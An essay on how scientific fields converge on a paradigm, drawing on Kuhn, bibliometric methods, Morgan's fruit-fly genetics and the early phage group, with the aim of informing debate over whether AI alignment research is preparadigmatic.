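# How scientific fields have converged on a paradigm, and what it implies for AI alignment research

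## What it means for a field to converge on a paradigm

A paradigm is the set of concepts, methods, model solutions and standards that most researchers in a scientific field share. Young fields usually lack one, and their members disagree about which problems matter, how to approach them and what would count as an answer. Some fields later converge, which means that most of their researchers come to share an object of study, a method, a set of problems or a theory. Geneticists converged on the fruit fly in the 1910s, earth scientists on plate tectonics in the 1960s, and many American psychologists on behaviorism, which most of them later abandoned. The trigger of a convergence is the event or condition that best explains why it happened when it did.

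Convergence is a practical question for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many of them call their field preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share a paradigm, and they have to decide how much effort to put behind any one approach. Committing too early leads to premature convergence, which is convergence beyond what the evidence at the time supports.

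### Kuhn's account

Most of this vocabulary comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist by training who became a historian of science. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (2012, first published 1962) describes optics before Newton as a contest between schools. Some writers thought light was particles given off by objects, some thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others explained it using something the eye sends out. Each school emphasized the phenomena its own theory explained best and made ad hoc adjustments to explain the rest. Every author rebuilt the subject from its foundations and wrote as much against the other schools as about light.

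The study of electricity shows how such a period can end. In the early eighteenth century there were nearly as many theories of electricity as notable experimenters. One group treated attraction and friction as basic and put off studying conduction. Another thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. If electricity was a fluid, one might try to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the jar. Kuhn considered this the most effective argument for the theory, even though it never quite accounted for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

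Franklin succeeded despite that gap, and Kuhn's condition for success explains why. A paradigm has to do better than its rivals at solving a few problems that practitioners have come to "recognize as acute". It need not solve any of them completely, and at the start it is mostly a promise of later success. It also has to leave enough problems open for researchers to work on.

Kuhn used the term "normal science" for the research that follows agreement on a paradigm. Researchers stop arguing over fundamentals, measure the quantities that matter under the paradigm, and work out what the theory implies. He compared this to puzzle-solving, because the researcher expects a solution to exist and knows roughly what it will look like. This narrow focus helps researchers make discoveries. For example, people who measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances had found no simple regularity. Coulomb,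 who assumed that particles of electric fluid act on one another at a distance, built special apparatus to measure the force between point charges and found the law that governs it.

An anomaly is a result that a paradigm should explain but does not. Researchers tolerate many anomalies. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in his introduction to Kuhn's book, gives the example of Robert Brown, who saw in 1827 that floating pollen grains jitter constantly under the microscope. The jitter remained a curiosity until the theory of molecules explained it. An anomaly threatens a paradigm when it disrupts routine work, for instance by casting doubt on a piece of equipment that everyone uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that Kuhn reserved the word "crisis" for a widespread loss of confidence in the paradigm. Even in a crisis, scientists give up one paradigm only when they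 have another to adopt. The new paradigm has usually solved few problems, so they choose it largely for its promise, and they may lose some of the old paradigm's explanations. Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion, even after it was accepted, could not explain how to prepare a combustible gas from carbon, which supporters of the older phlogiston theory had counted among their theory's strengths.

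Kuhn used "paradigm" in two senses, which he distinguished in a 1969 postscript. The first, which he renamed the disciplinary matrix, is everything that a community shares: its basic equations, its models of what the world is made of, its values (such as a preference for exact predictions) and its worked examples. The second, which he called an exemplar, is a single worked example that a field treats as the model for further work. Physics students, for instance, solve the inclined plane and the conical pendulum, then learn to see new problems as versions of those. An exemplar suggests puzzles and ways of attacking them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers also judge proposed solutions against it. Using "paradigm" for the whole framework and "exemplar" for the solved problem avoids most of the confusion between the two senses.

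### Vague terms and chosen cases

Critics have long complained that Kuhn's terms are too loose to test and that his evidence is a handful of selected cases. *An Indicator of Research Front Activity* (2009) traces the first complaint to Margaret Masterman, who pointed out in 1970 that Kuhn had never strictly defined "paradigm". Hacking credits her with finding twenty-one distinct uses of the word in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn put the number at twenty-two or more and attributed most of them to inconsistent style.

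Kuhn's more fundamental corrections were that a crisis usually but not always precedes a revolution, and that the competing schools of a "pre-paradigm" period each have their own paradigm. On this later view, a maturing field acquires a new kind of paradigm, one that supplies puzzles a clever researcher can count on solving. These concessions probably make his account more accurate, but they also make it harder to refute, since a revolution without a crisis no longer counts against it.

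Hacking calls Kuhn's structure "all too neat" and observes that Kuhn took physics as the prototype for all the sciences, even leaving out Darwin's revolution. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn believed that the natural sciences develop in this pattern and the social sciences do not, which makes psychology a doubtful case and leaves computer science's place unclear. *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) describes a 1986 proposal by Larry Laudan and other philosophers to restate Kuhn's paradigms and the competing notions in one neutral vocabulary, then see which theory of scientific change best matched the historical record. That would be fairer than letting each theorist pick examples, but it would still tend to miss fields that never converged, because they leave few famous episodes to study.

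### Four things a field can share

The idea of convergence is less vague when we specify what researchers have come to share. The early electricians shared an object of study, electricity, and most of them read each other's work, but their theories resembled one another only loosely. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century shared a method. They calculated with constant proportions and combining weights, which John Dalton's atomic theory had brought into common use, but they disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. Researchers studying light in the same period shared the problem of explaining polarization. Some explained it with particles and others with waves, and for some years the particle theory did better. Converging on a theory is a further step, and Kuhn thought that whether a community needs to take it depends on what the community does.

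Scientists can also work on an approach without believing it. For example, a chemist could use combining weights for a whole career while denying that atoms existed.

These distinctions affect how much evidence a field needs before it converges. Laboratories that agree on an object or a method can compare their results even if every current theory turns out to be wrong. Agreeing on a theory is riskier. Kuhn was fairly relaxed about that risk, and quoted Francis Bacon's maxim that truth comes out of error more readily than out of confusion. But the maxim holds only if researchers eventually notice the error.

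### Six candidate triggers

An event or condition counts as a trigger only if it came before most researchers adopted the paradigm and the timing of their shift is hard to explain without it. Six possible triggers are worth checking for in any field that converged.

One, which follows directly from Kuhn's condition, is that somebody solves a problem the rival schools had already agreed was important. This prior agreement matters because any school can point to problems it has solved that only it cares about.

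A confirmed quantitative prediction can win over people who had no stake in the problem. Kuhn thought that Kepler's planetary tables, which were far more accurate than any from Ptolemy's astronomy, were a major factor in converting astronomers to the Copernican system. Predictions are more persuasive when they are surprising, even if they are less quantitative. Poisson, an opponent of Fresnel's wave theory of light, showed that the theory implied a bright spot at the center of a disk's shadow, which seemed absurd. Fresnel demonstrated the spot, and French resistance to the theory collapsed. Kuhn warned that such cases are extremely rare. Most experiments that textbooks present as decisive, including Foucault's pendulum, came after the scientific community had already decided.

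A shared tool might bring researchers together even when no theory has prevailed over its rivals. In biology, the tool can be a standard organism, a species or strain that many laboratories agree to study so that they can combine their results. Kuhn gave this route little attention. Hacking thinks that Kuhn ranked experiment below theory, and notes that historians since the 1980s have treated instruments as an independent tradition.

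Another candidate is a common measure of success. Kuhn named five qualities that scientists look for in a theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He accepted that people interpret and weigh these qualities differently, so scientists with the same values can still disagree about which theory is better. A benchmark, meaning a shared task, dataset and score for comparing methods, leaves much less room for such disagreement, though the score may not measure anything important.

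Money and institutions can be a cause of convergence or a result of it. Kuhn wrote that in the natural sciences, specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum have usually accompanied a group's first single paradigm, which suggests they are results. But he limited the claim to the time before these institutions had acquired a prestige of their own, and he exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet an outside need. In such fields, funders could plausibly come first and help produce agreement.

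Generational replacement comes last. Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Kuhn quoted this but agreed only in part. He thought that some older scientists hold out for life, but that arguments of one sort or another persuade most scientists, a few at a time.

### Measuring convergence

Historians can usually say which side won, but it is harder to say when or how completely, and participants' recollections are a poor guide. One alternative is co-citation analysis, which maps schools of thought by counting which works or authors are cited together. Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, defined co-citation as how often later papers cite two documents together, and used it to draw a network of work in particle physics. White and Griffith (1981), in *Author cocitation*, applied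 the measure to authors. They assumed that authors cited together more often are more closely related, and their map of information science showed recognizable groups.

The most useful worked example is a study of American psychology's turn from behaviorism to the study of mental processes. Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues (2023), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, collected 332,498 articles from 529 journals, published between 1946 and 1990, and split them into five-year periods. For each pair of authors they computed an association strength, which is proportional to

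observed co-citations ÷ co-citations expected by chance.

The division corrects for fame, because two authors who each have ten times as many citations as the members of another pair would be cited together roughly a hundred times as often by chance alone. Software then places the authors on a map, with similar authors close together, and sorts them into clusters. The team repeated this for the 200, 800, 3,200 and 12,800 most-cited authors in each period, because including more authors adds both detail and noise.

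The method is attractive because nobody has to define "behaviorist" in advance, though a person still has to look at each cluster and name it. Earlier studies mostly compared specialist journals, and they missed the years in which the new approach appeared because the main cognitive journals date only from the 1970s. The method can also provide evidence about generational replacement. Engelen and colleagues looked up the birth years of the 25 most-cited authors in the behaviorist and cognitive clusters and compared median ages. This test is indirect because it uses the ages of an idea's leaders, while Planck's remark concerns its followers.

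A more general weakness of citations is that people also cite out of strategy or deference. *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls citation structure an indirect proxy and measures wording as well. It uses a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. It then compares the works that a paper cites with the works that later cite it. If those two sets resemble each other less than either resembles the paper itself, the paper seems to have changed the direction of later work. Of 668,979 astronomy publications, 0.8 percent met that test, while in 92.0 percent the earlier and later literature resembled each other more than either resembled the paper. In exoplanet research, papers kept citing the foundational work on stars while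 their vocabulary shifted to planet formation and habitability, a change that citations alone can miss. The technique detects local shifts around single papers and does not by itself show when a discipline converged. Neither references nor wording can show whether an author believes in an approach or merely uses it.

### Alignment research as a preparadigmatic field

No published study settles how far alignment research has converged, so the usual description of the field as "pre-paradigmatic" rests on what its researchers report. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki page from a group that works on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents and goals are), explains the term using Kuhn's ideas. It says the field has a generally accepted cluster of problems but no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress on them. Standards of evidence are unsettled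 too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on essays by Nora Ammann about what counts as evidence in the field and how to measure progress. It proposes rules such as preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see results.

The claim about shared problems is open to dispute. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify at least three ideals that researchers call alignment. For some researchers, an aligned system reliably does the task its developers intend. Others ask whether a system creates or worsens undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. A third group wants to prevent future systems from pursuing their own goals and taking control from humans. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in work of this kind, around 2016. These ideals can conflict. If a model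 is changed to state fewer falsehoods, someone worried about unreliable tools or misinformation will see progress, but someone worried about takeover may object that the change makes the model more capable without making it safer.

Both descriptions may be right, because they cover different groups of people. Dovetail writes from within a small theoretical community, while Jha and colleagues survey the machine-learning literature at large. Kuhn advised in 1969 finding the group of practitioners before looking for its paradigm, and he often had in mind groups of a hundred people or fewer. By that rule, alignment researchers probably form several communities, some much closer to agreement than others. Researchers dispute how the field as a whole could gain a paradigm.

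## Classical genetics and the fruit fly, 1910 to 1930

In 1900 three botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's pea experiments from the 1860s. By 1930 most biology textbooks presented a single physical theory of heredity as established knowledge. Under Mendel's rule, each parent contributes one unit for a trait, such as yellow or green seeds, and the two units separate unchanged when the offspring forms eggs or sperm. If one unit masks the other, a cross between two hybrids gives about three offspring with the masking trait for every one without it. Breeders soon found this ratio in many plants and animals. They called the units "factors" but disagreed about what a factor was.

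Walter Sutton, a student at Columbia University, argued in 1902 and 1903 that Mendel's factors lie on chromosomes, the threadlike bodies that become visible in dividing cells. Chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent, and the pairs separate when eggs and sperm form, just as the factors do. But this was only a parallel, and nobody had yet tied a trait like seed color to a particular chromosome. Many breeders used factors only to predict ratios. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* calls early genetics "purely instrumental" because the gene was in practice a conceptual tool, whether or not people thought it was physical. William Bateson, the English biologist who gave genetics its name, doubted that chromosomes had much to do with heredity.

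So did Thomas Hunt Morgan, an embryologist at Columbia. In a 1909 essay, quoted in Robert Robbins's introduction to a reissue of Morgan's *Sex Limited Inheritance in Drosophila* (1910), he complained that Mendelians were turning facts into factors "at a rapid rate". He objected that when one factor could not explain a result, they invented a second and then a third to make the explanation fit. *Chromosomes and Heredity*, a long article he published in August 1910, argued against the chromosome theory itself. An animal has far more traits than chromosomes, so if the theory were right, each chromosome would have to carry many factors, and offspring would inherit traits in groups. Morgan thought the evidence showed no such groups.

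Morgan's training probably added to his doubt. *The embryological origins of the gene theory* (Gilbert, 1978) contrasts him with his Columbia colleague Edmund Wilson. Wilson treated heredity and development as separate processes, so he could picture a stable nucleus that passes from parent to offspring and directs the embryo's growth. Morgan saw them as one problem, and fixed particles on a chromosome did little to explain how an egg becomes an animal.

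### The white-eyed fly

In July 1910, before his attack appeared, Morgan published the observation that would change his mind. A male fruit fly with white eyes had turned up in a culture of red-eyed flies that he had kept for nearly a year. He mated it with its red-eyed sisters and got 1,237 red-eyed offspring, plus three white-eyed males, which he attributed to new mutations and ignored. He then bred the red-eyed offspring with one another. The next generation had 2,459 red-eyed females, 1,011 red-eyed males, 782 white-eyed males and no white-eyed females.

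The pattern makes sense if the eye-color factor is on the X chromosome. A female fly has two X chromosomes and a male has one, so a son gets his only X from his mother, while a daughter gets one from each parent. The white-eyed male passed his X to all his daughters and none of his sons. His daughters had red eyes because the red factor on their other X masked the white one. Half of their sons received the X with the white factor and had no second X to mask it. None of their daughters could have white eyes, because each received an X with the red factor from her father.

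White-eyed females should be possible, though, if a white-eyed male mates with a female who carries the white factor. Morgan mated the original male with some of its daughters and got 88 white-eyed females and 86 white-eyed males, along with 129 red-eyed females and 132 red-eyed males. In one of four further tests, he crossed white-eyed females with red-eyed males, and all the daughters had red eyes and all the sons had white. White-eyed flies made up only 18 percent of the second generation, below the 25 percent that Mendel's rule predicts, probably because fewer of them survived to be counted.

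Morgan wrote that the red factor and a "sex factor" called X "are combined, and have never existed apart", but, as Robbins points out, he did not say outright that a chromosome carried both. Evidence from more mutants settled the question. *An Attempt to Analyze the Constitution of the Chromosomes* (1911) described four eye-color mutations together with short wings and yellow body color. Several of these traits were sex-linked, and the sex-linked ones tended to be inherited together, a pattern Morgan had not found a year earlier. Sometimes these traits separated, and Morgan proposed that paired chromosomes exchange segments when eggs form, a process later called crossing over. Because he had already said in print that the chromosome theory required traits to be inherited in groups, he could not easily dismiss the evidence from his own flies.

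### Sturtevant's map

Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, realized in 1911 that he could measure the distance between two linked genes by how often they separated. If exchanges can happen anywhere along a chromosome, two genes far apart will separate more often than two close together, so the percentage of offspring with a new combination of traits can stand for distance. By his own account, he went home and spent most of the night on the idea, neglecting his coursework. He published the resulting gene map in 1913 as *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in Drosophila*.

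Two of the six factors, both affecting eye color, never separated in his crosses, so he gave them one position, labeled "white" here. He built the map from short distances where he could. Yellow body and white eyes separated in 214 of 21,736 flies, or 1.0 percent. White and vermilion eyes separated in 29.7 percent, vermilion eyes and miniature wings in 3.0 percent, and vermilion eyes and rudimentary wings in 26.9 percent. One percent counts as one unit of distance, so with yellow at 0, white falls at 1.0, vermilion at 30.7, miniature at 33.7 and rudimentary at 57.6. The remaining pairs can be used to check the map, because he did not use them to build it.

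| Pair of genes | Distance on the map | Observed percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and vermilion | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| White and miniature | 32.7 | 33.7 |
| Yellow and miniature | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| White and rudimentary | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| Yellow and rudimentary | 57.6 | 37.6 |

In the first three rows the map comes within two points of the observed figure, which would be a strange coincidence if the genes did not lie in a line. In the last two rows the observed figure falls far short. Sturtevant's explanation was that a chromosome can exchange segments in two places at once. If both exchanges fall between the two genes, the second undoes the effect of the first. The fly shows its parents' original combination and the count misses both exchanges. For three genes in a row,

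percentage for the outer pair = first interval + second interval − 2 × percentage of double exchanges.

With vermilion as the middle gene, the figures for yellow and rudimentary imply double exchanges in 10 percent of eggs, which is half the difference between 57.6 and 37.6. The figures for white and rudimentary imply 5.7 percent. The two answers ought to be nearly the same, because yellow and white are only one unit apart, so totals from different crosses were evidently too rough for this calculation. Sturtevant used a better method, following several genes in the same cross and counting the double exchanges directly. *Meiotic Crossover Patterning* recounts that he found far fewer than chance would produce, because one exchange makes another nearby less likely. Hermann Muller, another member of the group, named this effect interference, and geneticists began to study as a puzzle what had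 looked like a defect in the map.

The map was also an exemplar, because anyone who found a new mutant now knew what to do with it. Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, describes the system it replaced. Until 1912 Morgan's group sorted mutants by organ, with a formula for each one that listed the factors present or absent, and new mutants kept forcing them to revise the old formulas. Adding a gene to the map, by contrast, left the others roughly where they were.

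### Bridges's exceptions

A skeptic could still say that the map only summarized breeding statistics. Calvin Bridges, another of Morgan's students, found a way to test the theory using cases in which inheritance did not follow the expected pattern.

When a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters should have red eyes and the sons white. Very occasionally, a daughter had white eyes like her mother, or a son had red eyes like his father. The Scientist's *Picturing Inheritance, 1916* puts the rate at about 1 female in 1,600. Bridges proposed that the mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate, which he called nondisjunction, so some of her eggs contained both X chromosomes and others contained neither. If a sperm carrying a Y, the male's other sex chromosome, fertilizes an egg with two white X chromosomes, it produces an XXY fly. This fly is female, because two X chromosomes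 make a fly female even when a Y is present, and it has white eyes because it received no X from its father. If a sperm with a red X fertilizes an egg with no X, it produces a red-eyed male.

So Bridges could predict from a fly's eyes which chromosomes he would see under the microscope. The Scientist reports that the exceptional females always had two X chromosomes and a Y. He could also predict a fly's offspring from her chromosomes. An XXY female has an extra chromosome to distribute among her eggs, so she should produce exceptional offspring much more often than a normal female does. XXY females did produce them more often, at a rate of about 4 percent.

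This was stronger evidence than Morgan's. In normal flies, factors and chromosomes might be inherited in parallel because both follow some other process in the cell. It is much harder to explain that way why rare errors in the inheritance of factors matched visible errors in the chromosomes, fly by fly. Bridges's full account, *Non-disjunction as Proof of the Chromosome Theory of Heredity*, opened the first issue of the journal *Genetics* in 1916. Morgan thought it did much to convince skeptics, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Calvin Blackman Bridges (1889-1938)*.

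### The standard fly and the rules for sharing it

Kohler shows that laboratories kept fruit flies mainly for student projects, since they were cheap and it did not matter if a beginner killed a few. Morgan was using them to test an idea about evolution, that intense selection could push a species into a period of rapid mutation. After about two years he had no results, and he complained about this to a colleague in January 1910. The mutants appeared over the next few months. Biology students often learn a version that gets this history backward, in which Morgan chose the fruit fly because it breeds in as little as ten days and has up to a thousand offspring.

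The mutants appeared because of the scale of the work. Visible mutations turn up in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, and few experiments of the time were large enough to catch them. William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough flies, but he was studying fertility and counted pupae to save time, so he never inspected large numbers of adults. Mapping then increased the supply of mutants, because measuring the distance between genes precisely meant counting many flies, which turned up new mutants that had to be mapped in turn. Kohler compares the fly to a breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes.

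Wild flies gave different results depending on where they came from, what they ate and the temperature, so critics could suspect that mapping worked only at Columbia. Morgan's students standardized the food, the culture bottles and the procedures for crosses. Over about a decade, Bridges also bred out hidden lethal genes and others that distorted results, and combined pieces of chromosome from many stocks until crosses came out as Mendelian theory predicted. This made the fly a standard organism, but flies bred to obey a rule are weak evidence for how widely the rule applies. The central claim, that chromosomes carry genes, is safer because Morgan's eye-color crosses came before this breeding work, and nobody could have bred flies to make errors in their chromosomes match their eye color.

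Morgan's group gave mutant stocks free of charge to any qualified researcher who asked, including new mutants that it was still working on. Kohler reconstructs the rules from the letters that went with the tubes of flies:

- Anyone who received stocks had to supply stocks in return if asked.
- Recipients told donors what experiments they planned, which made it awkward to poach a problem and spread news faster than journals did.
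- A person could hold a problem for a time, but tools belonged to everyone, although it was polite to ask before using a stock that had taken someone years to build.

When Curt Stern asked the group to leave him a problem that he and they had both started on, Sturtevant replied sharply that no one had copyright on a problem. Kohler knows of no serious abuse of the system.

In Morgan's group, credit for an idea went to whoever first made it work in an experiment, and the person who had suggested it was not owed even a formal acknowledgment. The rule suited Sturtevant and Bridges, who worked fast and steadily. Muller saw the consequences of an idea quickly but preferred experiments that took years. He came to believe that many of the group's best ideas had been his and that Morgan had devised the rule to deprive him of credit.

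Kohler attributes this openness mostly to abundance. The group had more mutants than anyone could study, so it gained nothing by hoarding them, and Morgan wrote in 1917 that "Drosophila is like the air we breathe". Sharing also served the group's interests. Students could take up the method knowing that they would still have flies after they left, and doubters could try it themselves. Kohler credits the exchange with turning mapping from one of several ways of doing genetics into the leading one. Others hoped for similar results from a small shrimp-like crustacean, flatworms, grasshoppers and fungus gnats, but none caught on.

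### What persuaded other geneticists

*The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity* (1915), by Morgan, Sturtevant, Muller and Bridges, gathered the evidence into one book, answered the standing objections, and ended with an appendix on how to breed the fly. The historian Stephen Brush traced the theory's reception in America and Britain in a 2002 study, which he summarizes in *Publications of Stephen G. Brush*. American geneticists had accepted it by 1920 and British geneticists by 1925, and by 1930 most general textbooks of biology, botany and zoology included it.

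Brush found that successful predictions helped win people over, but generally less than the theory's ability to explain what geneticists already wanted explained. The theory accounted for Mendel's ratios, sex-linked traits and nondisjunction. It also explained why the number of linkage groups, Morgan's bundles, matched the number of chromosome pairs. These explanations connected the study of breeding to the study of cells. Brush's finding fits Kuhn's condition that a paradigm must solve problems its field already considers acute. But explanation and prediction are hard to separate here. Nondisjunction explained flies with unexpected eye colors and also predicted what their chromosomes would look like, and it was probably persuasive because it did both. The maps especially impressed people outside genetics.

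Brush finds it remarkable that geneticists applied the theory to every organism when they had confirmed it only in the fruit fly. By a strict standard, that part of the convergence was premature. But Mendel's ratios and paired chromosomes occur in a great many species, so the generalization was reasonable, and later work confirmed it.

Bateson's case suggests how far the evidence could move an opponent. He and his colleague Reginald Punnett proposed a rival explanation for traits that are inherited together, called reduplication, in which germ cells with certain combinations of factors multiply more than others after the factors separate. This could reproduce the ratios without chromosomes, but nobody had seen germ cells multiply in that way, and the scheme became more complicated as breeders followed more genes. Sturtevant argued against it in 1914 with data from flies. Rushton (2013), in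 *William Bateson and the chromosome theory of heredity*, says Bateson objected because he thought adequate experiments were lacking. In a 1916 review of the Columbia group's book, Bateson also objected that the material of chromosomes looked almost uniform under every known test, and he could not believe that such a substance conferred the properties of life.

In December 1921 Bateson, then sixty, visited Morgan's laboratory and saw the evidence. In an address in Toronto later that month he conceded that particular chromosomes go with particular traits, and singled out Bridges's demonstrations. Rushton describes this acceptance as reluctant and limited to the basic claim that chromosomes carry the factors. The theory still did not help with the problems Bateson was working on, such as plants with variegated leaves. He kept looking for a theory of heredity and development based on vortices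 and waves, and had not found one when he died in 1926.

The dates also count against the idea that opponents had to die first. American geneticists came to agree within five years of the book, and Bateson conceded while he was still active. Recruitment may have mattered more than deaths, because the field was growing and Morgan's laboratory trained many of the newcomers. Money probably wasn't the trigger, since the Carnegie Institution of Washington began employing Sturtevant and Bridges in 1914, after their work had produced the first map. Its grant then kept the group together for decades. Britain may have lagged by five years because fewer people there had worked in the fly room, but the First World War and Bateson's standing could explain the delay just as well.

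### What mapping left out

Geneticists who adopted the theory also agreed, in practice, to set some questions aside, including what genes are made of. Nobody needed to know this to map them. In his 1934 Nobel lecture, Morgan said that at the level of genetic experiments it made no difference whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle.

Development was a more serious omission. A fly's eye cells and wing cells carry the same chromosomes, and a chromosome map does not explain why they turn out differently. Kohler reports that many biologists thought the fly group had given up too much by dropping development and evolution to study the mechanics of chromosomes. In *The Theory of the Gene*, Morgan (1917) regretted that the method had antagonized people "whose work lies in other directions" and tried to answer them. Gilbert thinks the change in embryology was more like a metamorphosis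 than a revolution, with a small group concerned with the nucleus and the rest of the cell growing rapidly into a new discipline. If so, geneticists agreed partly because the biologists who cared most about development could stay in embryology, where their objections no longer counted as dissent among geneticists.

In Germany, several leading geneticists continued to study wider questions about heredity and development. Carl Correns, one of the three scientists who rediscovered Mendel's work, showed in 1909 that leaf color in variegated four-o'clock plants is inherited only from the mother, which suggested that some heredity lies outside the nucleus. Richard Goldschmidt, who bred moths in Berlin, argued in 1927 that genes act by setting the speed of chemical reactions in the embryo. Both lines of work were compatible with the view that chromosomes carry genes.

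Geneticists probably lost little by setting aside the question of development. Bateson's vortices suggested no experiments, and Goldschmidt had no good way to measure the reactions he proposed. When biologists did make headway, they used the fly. Edward Lewis, a student of Sturtevant's, studied mutants in which one body segment develops like another, and Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus searched systematically for mutations that disrupt the embryo. The three shared a Nobel Prize in 1995. Neglecting heredity outside the nucleus more likely did real harm. Fly geneticists had little reason to look for it, and botanists and people who studied microbes did most of the work. In the 1960s biologists established that chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that Correns's leaf colors depend on, contain their own genes.

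## Bacteriophage, DNA and the start of molecular biology, 1938 to 1958

Fly geneticists could map genes without knowing what genes are made of, and flies were too complicated to help anyone find out. Biologists found the answer between 1938 and 1958 by studying bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Two separate convergences took place in this period. In the 1940s a small group of researchers agreed to study the same few viruses with the same methods, and in the 1950s biologists in general came to accept that genes are made of DNA. The virus group helped bring about that acceptance, but the earliest strong evidence for DNA came from outside the group, and the group's leader did nothing with it when he heard about it.

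### Delbrück and the growth experiment

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. For two decades after their discovery in the 1910s, researchers disagreed about what they were. Some thought they were living parasites, and others thought they were enzyme-like proteins made by the bacteria. The National Academies Press memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* credits Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger with laying the foundations of modern phage research in these years. But Schlesinger died in 1936, Burnet changed fields soon afterward, and neither left students to continue the work.

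Max Delbrück was a German theoretical physicist who came to biology looking for new physics. The biography *Max Ludwig Henning Delbruck (1906–1981)* traces his interest in biology to "Light and Life", a lecture that Niels Bohr gave in 1932. Light behaves like a wave in some experiments and like a stream of particles in others, and physicists need both descriptions. Bohr suggested that biologists might find something similar in living things. Delbrück hoped that studying reproduction closely would reveal such a paradox and lead to principles as radical as those of quantum mechanics.

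In 1937 Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to learn fly genetics from Morgan's group, which had moved there, but he found its jargon too hard to master in a reasonable time. After missing a seminar on phage by Emory Ellis, a cancer researcher, he went to ask Ellis about it. Ellis showed him a layer of bacteria dotted with clear spots, called plaques. Each plaque had started from a single phage particle, so researchers could count the invisible viruses by counting plaques. Delbrück, who later described phages as "something like atoms in biology", asked to join the work.

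Their paper of 1939, *The Growth of Bacteriophage*, presented the one-step growth experiment, though Ellis already had growth curves of this kind when the two men met. The experimenter mixes phages with bacteria and then dilutes the mixture so heavily that newly released phages rarely meet another bacterium. Every few minutes he plates a sample and counts the plaques. An infected bacterium produces one plaque as long as it is intact, so the count stays level until the bacteria burst, when it rises in a single step. The length of the level stretch is the time a phage takes to multiply, and

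phages released per bacterium = plaques after the step ÷ plaques before it.

Typically one phage became about 200 in half an hour.

That figure is an average over many bacteria. To measure how many phages a single bacterium releases, Ellis and Delbrück used a single-burst experiment, which Burnet had largely anticipated. The experimenter divides a very dilute mixture among many small tubes. If the tubes contain an average of *m* infected bacteria, the fraction with none is expected to be *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>. With *m* = 0.2, about 82 percent of the tubes have none, 16 percent have one, and fewer than 2 percent have more. So in about nine in ten of the tubes that yield new phages, the phages all come from a single bacterium.

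The National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993) quotes Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who later joined the work, remembering Delbrück's early papers as "a little green island of logic in the mud-flat of conflicting reports". It also describes Delbrück's next project, with Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy. They studied how some bacteria come to survive a phage that kills the rest and pass on their resistance. If contact with the phage made a small proportion of bacteria resistant, separate cultures would contain similar numbers of resistant cells, apart from sampling error. If resistance arose by chance mutation beforehand, a culture with an early mutation would contain a large family of resistant cells, and many other cultures would contain few or none. In 1943 Luria and Delbrück reported that the numbers varied far more than sampling error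 allows, which pointed to mutation. Many biologists had thought that bacteria adapt to their surroundings and pass on the adaptation. The 1943 result was the first good evidence that bacteria have genes like those of higher organisms.

### The phage treaty and the summer course

Most phage workers still used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. When two laboratories disagreed, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or they were studying different things. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) describes what Delbrück's colleagues called the phage treaty, which he negotiated in 1944. Participants agreed to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, all of which infect strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Delbrück was also outspoken about the need for precisely standardized techniques. The T phages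 became standard organisms, as the fruit fly had before them, but this time researchers chose them by explicit agreement.

The treaty let a small group combine its results. One laboratory could measure how fast T2 multiplied, another could study its mutants and a third could photograph it, and all three would be describing the same virus. *Delbruck*, an article in Caltech's magazine Engineering and Science about Delbrück's 1969 Nobel Prize, reports that most of the work used just two phages, T2 and T4. It also reports that Delbrück and Luria set aside 25 years of other people's results and began again. Much of that older work would have been hard to compare with anything new, because it used so many strains and methods.

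The T phages generally kill the bacteria they infect, so researchers could not use them to study lysogeny, in which a phage settles inside a bacterium without killing it and passes to the bacterium's descendants. Lysogeny matters to genetics because the virus becomes part of what the cell inherits. Bertani, a biologist who studied lysogeny, accepts in his memoir *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century* (2004) that restricting materials helps laboratories work together, but adds that too much restriction stifles new areas and delays some discoveries. The delay here was probably short. André Lwoff at the Pasteur Institute in Paris met the phage group in 1946 and enjoyed its company, but he never took its course, and he began working on lysogeny in about 1949. The treaty's harm was limited because it bound only the people who had agreed to it.

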